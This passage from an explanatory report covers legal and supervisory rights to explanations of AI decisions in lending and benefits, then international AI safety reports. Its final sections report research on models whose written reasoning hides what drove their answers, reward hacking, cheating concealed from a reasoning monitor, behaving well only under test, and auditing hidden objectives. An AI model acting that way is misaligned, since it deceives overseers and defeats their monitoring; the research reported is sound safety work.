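The amendments did not change Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a compliance briefing from July, explains that provisions lawmakers had not postponed would apply from 2 August, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* agrees that dates the amendments didn't address stayed the same. Formally, then, people already have the right to an explanation under Article 86.

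In practice, Article 86 may cover hardly anyone yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk now don't start until December 2027, so a bank could argue that its model isn't legally high-risk before then. A clearer obstacle is that the amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if someone significantly changes the design afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for any lending model it uses today, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

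The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them has also been delayed. Someone who doesn't know that a bank used AI is unlikely to ask about it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for doing too little to ease the Act's demands on high-risk systems, which she thinks are excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mainly gave itself more time. She is right that a delay doesn't make the duties lighter once they start, but it does harm people whom an AI system turns down before then.

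### One refusal in December 2026

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant with the score of 0.35 this month. Which right applies depends on how the bank reached its decision.

| How the refusal came about | Main right to an explanation |
|---|---|
| The bank's software refused without real human involvement | GDPR, against the bank |
| A credit agency's score effectively decided the matter | GDPR, against the agency for its score |
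| A loan officer weighed the score with other evidence | National law under the Consumer Credit Directive; Article 86 once it covers the model |
| An official weighed a score before refusing a benefit | National administrative law; Article 86 once it covers the system |

The third row covers the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions apply from 20 November 2026. The lender's assessment only has to *involve* automated processing of personal data for the consumer's rights to apply. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) lists what the consumer can then request: human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to express a view, and a review of the decision. EU directives work through national laws, so applicants would rely on their own country's version.

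Under the GDPR, a lender would break the rules by telling an applicant only "your score was too low" or by giving only the formula. A letter like this would have a good chance of complying: "We used your income of €40,000 and your debts of €15,000. Your debts were too high for your income. If you had owed €9,000, we would have offered you the loan."

If €6,000 of that debt belongs to someone else, the applicant can spot the mistake, have the bank correct it, and contest the refusal. The right works best in cases like this. If the debt figure is correct but the model also marked the applicant down for their postcode, the letter is incomplete and the applicant has no way of knowing. They could complain to the data protection authority, but they would need some reason to suspect a problem.

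A benefit claimant is in a weaker position where an official genuinely makes the final decision, because consumer credit law doesn't apply and the authority may not have to comply with Article 86 until 2030. The claimant's rights then depend largely on national law. A French law passed in 2016 covers decisions taken *on the basis of* an algorithm, so it still applies when an official makes the final decision. On request, the authority must generally disclose how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data it used and their sources, and the parameters applied to that person, with their weights where appropriate.

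### Beyond the European Union

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Unlike the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, the convention is a treaty, although it binds only those that ratify it.

Its main provision on explanation concerns remedies. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, states must ensure that relevant information is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. The information should be enough for them to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". This covers more decisions than the GDPR's rule on those based "solely" on automated processing, and would help the benefit claimant.

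The convention offers the loan applicant less than the benefits claimant because it covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to address risks from other private companies. It also leaves the detailed rules to states, so neither person could use the treaty alone to demand a particular letter from a bank or benefits office.

For decades, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, often in standard phrases such as "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits". Applicants can learn from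 this what counted against them, but not how much lower their balances should have been.

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 is closer to the GDPR. People can ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, and companies must provide clear information about the criteria and procedures, except where this would reveal trade secrets. If a company withholds information for that reason, the national authority may audit the system for discrimination. This is narrower than the CJEU's solution, because an audit for discrimination doesn't necessarily give the individual any reasons.

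### Can companies carry out these duties?

Nannini and colleagues compared the policy documents in their review with research on explanation methods. They concluded in 2023 that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act set clear requirements for explaining decisions to the people affected. This finding is now partly out of date, because the CJEU has clarified the GDPR and the final AI Act contains Article 86. They also criticized lawmakers for paying little attention to whether companies could produce valid explanations, or whether the recipients would interpret them correctly, and this criticism remains strong.

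The EU's draft AI Liability Directive would have helped people who suffered harm. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence, such as logs and datasets, when a high-risk system was suspected of causing damage. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025.

The most detailed practical advice came from Britain. The data protection regulator, the ICO, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020, with separate parts for compliance teams, technical staff and managers. It is guidance and not a legal code. It divides explanations into six types, which for the refused loan would answer these questions:

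- rationale: why did the model give this score?
- responsibility: who built and runs the system, and whom can the applicant ask for a review?
- data: which data did the bank use, and where did they come from?
- fairness: what did the bank do to avoid bias?
- safety and performance: how accurate and reliable is the model?
- impact: how did the bank consider the effects on applicants?

SHAP and LIME help with only the first of these. A bank can answer most of the others from good records, even if its model is a black box. The rationale is the difficult part, and it is also what most refused applicants want to know. Britain has since amended its version of Article 22, so companies there can't assume that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions still apply unchanged.

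Facebook, now Meta, sponsored a more direct test through its Open Loop programme, which in 2020 and 2021 asked firms in the Asia-Pacific region to apply draft guidance on explaining AI to their own products. Testing rules before making them binding is a good idea, because firms can find instructions that sound clear but don't work for a real product. But Meta has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and firms that join such a programme are probably more cooperative than average, so such a trial can't show how a company would behave if it wanted to hide the reasons for its decisions.

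Some recent research is more pessimistic about the technical methods. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 paper by the legal scholar Łukasz Górski, who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and another by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. SHAP, for example, has this limitation because it divides up a score without testing whether the score was justified. The legal right to an explanation is still useful, because the applicant with someone else's debt in their file needs only to see the figure to spot the mistake.

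### What the standards add

Laws use words such as "clear" and "meaningful", so companies look to technical standards for more specific guidance. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification on explainability, helps them choose a method by describing approaches to explaining AI systems and relating them to the needs of different groups, such as developers, policymakers and end users. A bank could use it to see why a tool that suits its engineers may not suit its customers. The specification sets no minimum score for explanations, and following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

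IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is roughly a good manual. At level 3 they can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a different situation, which resembles a counterfactual. A bank could require level 4 in its contract with a supplier and check that the function exists. But the levels mainly grade what people can ask, so the bank would still have to test whether the answers were true.

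The European standards matter most for the AI Act, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest are still under development, so providers have no harmonised standard for how interpretable a system must be under Article 13. Even a complete set wouldn't define a "clear and meaningful" explanation under Article 86, because the standards cover the requirements for building high-risk systems, and Article 86 is a duty on the organisations that use those systems.

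## Financial supervisors and models that cannot be fully explained, 2021 to 2026

Companies are still waiting for most of the AI Act's technical standards, but banks and insurers already answer to supervisors who can ask how a model works. Supervisors want to know both whether a firm could fail and whether it treats its customers properly, and a model that nobody understands can cause problems in both areas. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which explainability was the AI issue firms raised most often with their supervisors.

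*Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper published in September 2025, is the main international study of how supervisors should treat financial models that can't be fully explained. The views in it are those of its four authors, not of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper argues that supervisors should sometimes let a firm use such a model, provided it clearly outperforms simpler ones and other safeguards compensate for the missing explanation.

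### Why capital rules distrust black boxes

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from around the world, sets the international minimum for capital. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results, and must hold capital worth at least 8% of the total. The rules set standard risk weights, but a bank can ask permission to calculate its own with an internal model that estimates how likely each borrower is to default.

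Such a bank benefits from an optimistic model. The loss it should expect on a group of loans is

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{probability of default}\times\text{share lost on default}\times\text{amount lent}$$

Suppose the bank has lent £100 million and loses half of any loan that defaults. If the true probability of default is 4%, it should expect to lose £2 million. If its model puts the probability at 2%, the bank will expect to lose only £1 million and can hold less capital against the loans. An examiner who can read the model can ask why the estimate is so low and check the answer, but if the model is a black box, the examiner may not discover the error until borrowers stop paying.

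In 2001, while preparing to allow internal models, the Basel Committee warned that a "black box" that bank staff didn't understand well gave no confidence in the estimates. The later Basel III reforms withdrew the most advanced modelling options for some types of risk and set minimum values for inputs and results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has nonetheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

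The capital rules also require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Two Dutch supervisors have pointed out that AI can produce a result that isn't intuitive but is more accurate than a traditional model's. An examiner who applied the rule literally would reject the better estimate. But surprising results can also be wrong, like the finding that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, and an examiner who can't see inside the model has little basis for distinguishing accurate results from wrong ones.

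### What the guidelines in five jurisdictions required

Few national authorities have guidelines on model risk management. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines issued between 2011 and 2023 by authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most focused on models that banks use to calculate capital, and only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The others implied it, because a bank can't meet their requirements without understanding its model.

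| Stage | What the guidelines generally expect | Why this is hard with a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Directors and senior managers understand models well enough to challenge them | Even specialists can't follow every step |
| Documentation | The bank records the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits | The logic is spread over thousands or billions of weights |
| Validation | People who didn't build the model check that its design is sound | They can test its results but can't trace how it reached them |
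| Use and monitoring | Staff question results that make no sense and watch for changes that affect the model | They may not know which changes matter |

The guidelines also tell banks to rate each model's risk and to check the riskier ones more often and more thoroughly. Models get a higher rating if they are complex or used in important decisions. A complex lending model therefore gets a high rating, and the bank has to document and validate it in more detail than a simple one. Explanation becomes most relevant, "somewhat ironically" in the paper's words, for the models that lack it.

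It is sensible to check a risky model more closely, although some of the extra checks require information that nobody has. Validators can run twice as many tests on a deep network, but they can't write a fuller account of its logic to satisfy the guidelines.

The guidelines have two other gaps that affect AI in particular. Banks must check a model again after changing it, but it is unclear what counts as a change when a model updates itself as new data arrive. The guidelines also barely cover customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would require banks to tell customers when AI affects a decision about them, explain the decision simply, and give them a way to complain.

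### Five limitations of explanation techniques

A bank that uses a black-box model might try to satisfy the guidelines with SHAP, LIME or counterfactual explanations. The paper lists five limitations of these techniques, several of which earlier experiments had demonstrated.

| Limitation | How it could affect a letter refusing a loan |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The letter blames debt, but the model relied on something else |
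| Instability | A slightly different income produces a very different explanation |
| Inability to generalise | An explanation that holds for the bank's test data fails for new kinds of applicant |
| No ground truth | Nobody has an agreed measure of whether the letter is correct or complete |
| Misleading interpretations | The reason sounds plausible and is wrong |

The lack of a ground truth for explanations is probably the most awkward problem for supervisors. They can require a lender's predictions to reach a certain accuracy, because they can eventually check which loans defaulted, but they can't set a similar minimum for explanations until there is agreement on how to score them.

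Supervisors will also need better-trained staff to judge what firms submit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand, so an examiner could easily accept an impressive chart without noticing what it leaves out.

### Models that firms buy from someone else

Many firms use AI built by other companies. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said this was why they only partly understood their AI technologies. Suppliers often keep the design and training data secret, which makes independent validation difficult. Yet a bank must generally meet the same requirements for a model it buys as for one it builds.

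The reviewed guidelines differed on this. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's principles accept that a bank may have to validate a model with the best information it can get. The 2022 standards from the United Arab Emirates' central bank are much stricter and treat a third-party model that the firm doesn't fully understand as not fit for purpose.

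The Emirati rule gives banks a good argument when a supplier refuses to answer questions. It is reasonable for a lending model, since a bank that can't get answers could use a model it understands instead. It is much harder to apply to large language models, which most financial firms can't afford to build and nobody fully understands. Read literally, the rule would stop a bank from using one even to summarise internal documents. The US approach avoids this, but outside tests reveal faults only in the situations tested.

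### The options for supervisors

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms should use inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least explain black-box models with sufficiently informative techniques. One technique may not be enough, so supervisors could require several. For example, a validator might use a global method to study the whole model, while a customer might receive a counterfactual explanation.

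LIME and SHAP often explain the same decision differently, so a bank with five methods could pick whichever explanation suits it. The paper doesn't resolve this problem. Supervisors could reduce the risk by requiring the bank to decide in advance which method to use for each question and what to do when two methods conflict.

A second option is to require more explanation where more is at stake. The paper illustrates this with a chart, which Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* describes. Document summaries need little explanation even though the models are complex, while financial forecasts need a lot even though the models are simple. Lending and insurance underwriting are the hardest cases because they combine complex models with a high need for explanation.

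Supervisors could also require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs, including on very unusual inputs. This is close to Rudin's milder proposal that organisations introducing a black box should report how accurate the alternative interpretable models were.

The most controversial option is a waiver, which would let a supervisor allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the decision would also depend on how risky the use is. The paper argues that banning such models could stop banks and insurers from managing risks better and improving their service.

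The waiver would come with safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the results are stable and repeatable, some of them by outsiders;
- continuous monitoring of the model's output;
- stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it could do serious harm and a flaw appears.

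Human oversight may be the weakest of these, because loan officers and recruiters in experiments often failed to correct biased models. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

The paper also leaves firms to set the explainability standards and doesn't specify who would approve each waiver. A bank could make almost any shortfall look limited by writing a lenient standard, so a supervisor would have to examine the standard as well as the model.

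### One credit model, step by step

In an invented example, a bank uses a readable points system to decide on personal loans and wants to replace it with a random forest of 500 decision trees. Lending is a high-risk use, so the bank has to justify the change. It takes old loans with known outcomes and looks at the 10,000 borrowers each model ranks as safest.

| Test data | Defaults with the points system | Defaults with the random forest |
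|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 500 | 400 |
| Recession | 900 | 780 |
| People with short credit histories | 700 | 710 |

If each default costs £5,000, the forest saves £500,000 in an ordinary year and £600,000 in a recession. It is no better for people with short credit histories, so the bank has no good reason to use it for them and keeps the points system. (The comparison also reveals little about the people the bank refused in the past, because it never learned whether they would have repaid.)

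The bank's explainability standard has two requirements. Every refused applicant must get a counterfactual that the bank has checked by running the altered application, and the three most important factors must stay the same when the application changes very slightly. The forest always meets the first requirement but meets the second for only 94% of refusals, so 300 of the 5,000 refusals each year would come with unstable reasons.

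A supervisor might consider that shortfall small enough for a waiver, but the waiver would cover only the supervisor's own requirements. The bank would still have to give those 300 people the reasons that data protection or credit law requires. The simplest solution is to let the points system decide their applications, which works better than asking a loan officer to approve a result the officer cannot explain.

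The stability tests should concentrate on retraining. A trained random forest gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a version trained on another year's data might give a different one. The bank can keep a fixed set of applications, run them through each new version, and investigate any large changes in score before using that version.

The circuit breaker can't wait for defaults, because many borrowers take months to fall behind. The bank can instead watch whether the scores are changing. A common measure is the population stability index:

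$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of applicants expected in each band of scores and $a_i$ is the actual share. Suppose the bank expected 30% low scores, 40% medium and 30% high, but this month the shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. The index is about 0.28. Lenders often treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift, so the software would stop using the forest and go back to the points system while staff investigate. The index shows that the forest is scoring a very different set of people from the ones the bank expected, but not that the forest is wrong.

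The bank might also want to use the forest to calculate its capital. Here Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to allow complex models only for certain risks and loans, or to apply a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its risk-weighted assets:

$$\text{risk-weighted assets}=\max(\text{model result},\ \text{floor}\times\text{standard result})$$

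Suppose the standard method gives £1 billion and the forest gives £600 million. (The real floor applies to the bank's total, so assume it has no other assets.)

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Forest with no floor | £600 million | £48 million |
| Basel III floor of 72.5% | £725 million | £58 million |
| Stricter floor of 85% | £850 million | £68 million |
| Standard method | £1 billion | £80 million |

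With the 85% floor, the bank still gains from using the forest, but a serious mistake in the forest can't reduce the bank's capital below £68 million. This protects depositors without anyone having to understand the model, but it doesn't help applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

### How other financial bodies handle the same problem

After consulting on machine learning in capital models, the European Banking Authority published a report in 2023. The authority recognised that complex models may perform better but are harder to understand, and it wanted banks to balance the two by avoiding unnecessary complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues build on this approach, treating it as a first step and waivers as a more consequential one.

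In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, identified model risk, data quality and governance as AI-related weaknesses that could threaten financial stability, especially in firms that don't govern their AI well. A bad lending model at one bank mostly hurts that bank and its customers, but many banks could lose money at once if their models had the same hidden fault. The Board used a US definition of explainability, "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is closer to what the Financial Stability Institute calls interpretability.

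Insurance supervisors have more detailed advice. The IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) comes from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members cover more than 200 jurisdictions. It creates no new requirements but shows how the existing principles apply to AI. Supervisors should require insurers to explain their systems' results meaningfully, particularly where these could affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could do this in several ways:

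- use only simple, explainable systems;
- use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models;
- use complex systems together with tools such as SHAP and LIME, and document the tools' limits.

If a highly complex system still can't be explained well enough, the IAIS recommends guardrails or human oversight. This is looser than the waiver for banks in that an insurer doesn't have to show that the complex system performs better. But it is stricter when risks are high or tools are inadequate, because the IAIS then advises insurers to consider a simpler model, however well the complex one performs. A system should also fail safely or pass the case to a person when conditions arise that it can't handle.

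The paper's sample explanations show how easily a firm could comply without explaining much. In one, an insurer tells a customer that it flagged a claim because of "the timing and nature of the incident". Even if the insurer had used a readable decision tree, the customer wouldn't know from this explanation what was suspicious. Insurers have a reason to be vague here, because details could help people commit fraud. In another sample, a chatbot says it is 85% confident in its answer, which is a useful warning but gives no reason for the answer.

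The paper's advice on hidden assumptions is better. It recommends that, for some high-risk uses, insurers regularly write down the causal relationships their models imply, so that managers can question them. Ice cream sales and shark attacks in the United States rise together because hot weather increases both. A pricing model could pick up a similar correlation and charge people more for something that has no effect on their risk.

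EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, consulted on a draft opinion about AI governance in February 2025 and published the final version that August. The opinion is for national supervisors and mostly concerns uses that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, such as pricing motor insurance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count the draft among the documents that already link the amount of explanation to the level of risk.

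### Are complex models really more accurate?

The case for waivers assumes that complex models are sometimes clearly better. However, Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, said in 2023 that complex models don't always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, similarly observes that many organisations keep investing in unexplainable tools because they assume these are better.

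The two positions are compatible in principle, because a waiver would require proof of better performance. If OSFI and the institute are right, few lending models would qualify. The evidence on data in tables supports this view, including the readable model that matched the black boxes in FICO's competition. *Managing explanations* itself cites research that proposes restricting a credit model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability. A bank that compared its black box only with a badly built scorecard would miss such options, so the quality of the simple model matters as much as the size of the performance gap.

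### What has changed in the guidelines

Canada acted first when its supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of *Guideline E-23* (2025) on 11 September, three days after the Financial Stability Institute published a paper that had reviewed the draft. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. According to the law firm DWW, the old guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers anything that "processes input data to generate results". OSFI explains in the accompanying letter that it added guidance on explainability because respondents had asked for more.

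Under the new guideline, a bank should consider how explainable a model needs to be before building it, and whether a black box needs alternative controls. Independent reviewers check whether the results are explainable enough for the intended use. Changes to a model's parameters should prompt a review, which partly addresses models that update themselves.

OSFI also lets firms approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. This resembles the proposed waiver but is more permissive, because the model doesn't have to outperform a simpler one and the firm makes the decision itself. Supervisors will have to examine those justifications closely, because a firm that has already paid for a model can usually find a reason to use it.

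In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents that the agencies withdrew, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and the bank examiners' handbook on model risk, whose 2021 edition had addressed explainability. Both US documents in the Financial Stability Institute's review have therefore been replaced or withdrawn.

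The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise banks for not following it. According to American Banker, it also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk management still applies to those tools, and the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance still covers ordinary lending models, and separate US law still requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

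Britain has kept the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which apply only to firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. This leaves out many smaller lenders. In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms to discuss AI under the principles (PRA, 2025). In separate meetings on AI with the Bank of England, most firms saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to a text that RegAlert carries. That is weak evidence that the principles are sufficient, because firms generally prefer fewer rules. Since April 2026 the principles have also applied to the models that the firms they cover use in stress tests, according to the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026).

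Outside the five jurisdictions, Singapore issued guidelines in October 2026 that let financial firms adapt their approach to their risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026).

### Project Noor

Supervisors who rely on a bank's own explanations can't easily tell whether the bank has picked a convenient explanation. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is developing tools that would let them check for themselves. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype for verifying whether a model is transparent, treats similar customers consistently, and holds up under testing. The Hub's Hong Kong centre leads the work with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and the Saudi Central Bank has also joined.

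With a tool like Noor, a prototype from the BIS Innovation Hub, an examiner could change the income or debt in a loan application and see which factors affect the result and by how much. This would work only if the bank gave the examiner access to the model it uses in practice. Noor draws on the same field of research as existing explanation techniques, so it wouldn't remove their limitations. The Hub doesn't intend Noor to set standards, and banks remain responsible for explaining their models.

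Noor has not yet published results. In September 2026 Eddie Yue, the head of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, expected tests of the prototype in the last quarter of the year and hoped to launch it in early 2027, according to *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Both banks and supervisors would be able to use it. The most useful result would be a measure of how often the tool finds faults deliberately hidden in a model, because a supervisor needs to know that before trusting a report of no faults.

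## General-purpose AI and the international scientific reports, 2024 to 2026

Tools like Noor suit models that score applications, but large language models produce text, and most supervisors have not yet decided how much explanation to expect from them. Three international efforts by experts have considered whether anyone can explain what these models do: the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore meetings where researchers agree on priorities for safety research, and a new UN scientific panel.

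### What changes when the model writes text

Suppose the bank gives a language model a whole loan application, including payslips and a covering letter, and asks whether to lend. If each word of a 500-word letter counts as a feature, SHAP needs 2<sup>500</sup> expected scores, a number with 151 digits. Software can reduce the work by grouping words or taking samples, but the applicant would still get a list of influential words, and a word like "although" explains little by itself.

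The bank may not even have a stable decision to explain. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score *z*, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one word at random:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "refuse" a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%. Two identical applications would then get different answers 42% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "refuse" rises to 84%, and the answers differ 26% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, the software picks "refuse" almost every time. This makes the decision consistent but doesn't help explain why the model gave "refuse" the higher probability.

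Unlike a scoring model, a language model will write a reason for its decision when asked. But it writes the reason as it writes any other text, by predicting plausible words, so the reason may have little to do with the decision.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. They gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. On new questions, the models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported A without mentioning the pattern. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

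*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of the 912 who answered thought this more likely than not.

### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired all three editions of the report that governments requested at Bletchley. Across those editions, the experts' view of explaining AI decisions has changed less than the AI models have.

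| Edition | Explaining an output | Studying a model's inner workings |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Techniques are "severely limited" | Not yet useful in practice or competitive with other methods |
| First, January 2025 | Developers understand little about how their models operate | Some progress, but research is at an early stage |
| Second, February 2026 | Researchers cannot yet do it reliably | Uncommon, and not known to compete with other ways of evaluating models |

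The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which 75 experts worked on for about six months, concluded that simply asking a language model to explain its decision tends to produce a misleading answer. The reason it gave, which applies to almost any chatbot, is that developers train models to produce outputs that people reward, not to produce them for the right reasons or in a self-consistent way.

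The experts were nearly as cautious about separate explanation techniques. Researchers have documented "interpretability illusions", which are convincing but wrong accounts of how a model works. Nobody has an objective standard that would expose all such errors, so the experts wanted researchers to show that an interpretation helps with a practical task, such as finding a fault. Interpretability tools often did no better than simpler methods on such tasks. The experts considered documentation one of the most practical ways to make a model more transparent, and ETSI had asked developers for something similar.

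Ninety-six experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition. Models improved markedly at programming and scientific reasoning during the year it covered, but the report still described research on explaining them as nascent.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because a model has billions or trillions of parameters and spreads information across many neurons, the small units that make up a network. Existing techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. These problems make it harder to set safety standards and to decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

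They also report that experts disagree considerably about how promising interpretability is. The best argument for it is that models have become better at telling a test from real use. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass any number of them, and examining its internal workings might be the only way to detect this. Sceptics can reply that interpretability researchers have rarely found anything that ordinary testing would have missed.

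In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is good evidence that auditors need more than the ability to question a model, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour.

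According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic began analysing the internal workings of its models in 2025 to study their awareness of being tested. Here a leading developer is using interpretability in practice, but its purpose is to look for dangerous behaviour, and the analysis would not explain to loan applicants why a bank rejected them.

### Does the written reasoning mention what mattered?

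Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer. If this text faithfully described the model's computation, it would largely solve the problem of explaining these models' decisions. A bank, for example, could keep the text and give the applicant a summary.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Leaving aside a correction for switches that happen by chance, the measure is

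$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

There were six kinds of hint. In one, the user said a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In another, a message gave the answer and stated that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access to a system.

| How often the reasoning mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
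|---|---|---|
| Average over all six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning usually omitted the hint. These unfaithful texts were longer, on average, than the faithful ones.

The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. Training it to reach more correct answers through reasoning made that reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

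A bank could run the same kind of test by giving its model each application with and without the postcode. Suppose the model refuses 40 applicants whom it would accept if their postcodes were missing, and its reasoning mentions the postcode in 10 of those cases. The other 30 explanations would contain respectable reasons, perhaps about debt, and only the comparison would show that the postcode had decided the outcome. Because outputs vary, the bank would have to run each version several times to be sure that the postcode had made the difference.

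These results come from two early-2025 models that newer ones have replaced, and from questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that the written reasoning is more informative when a task is so hard that the model needs to write out its steps. A model can't easily leave out a step it depends on, which is a good reason to trust the reasoning more in a long mathematical problem than in a loan decision, where the model could reach an answer from the first page of the file.

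Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. In another 2025 study, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Bengio and colleagues include this warning in their list of safeguards. If a bank trained its model to write only acceptable reasons for refusals, the model might therefore still make the same refusals.

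### Attribution graphs

Besides a model's written reasoning, researchers can draw evidence from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside the network step by step. According to the interim edition, thorough investigations were known only for very small networks doing very simple tasks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) went well beyond this with a method for drawing an attribution graph, a map of the steps that led from one prompt to one output.

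The standard view in 2025 was that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which would make a map of neurons unreadable. The researchers therefore worked with "features", patterns of activity that mostly have one meaning each. Their method has five steps:

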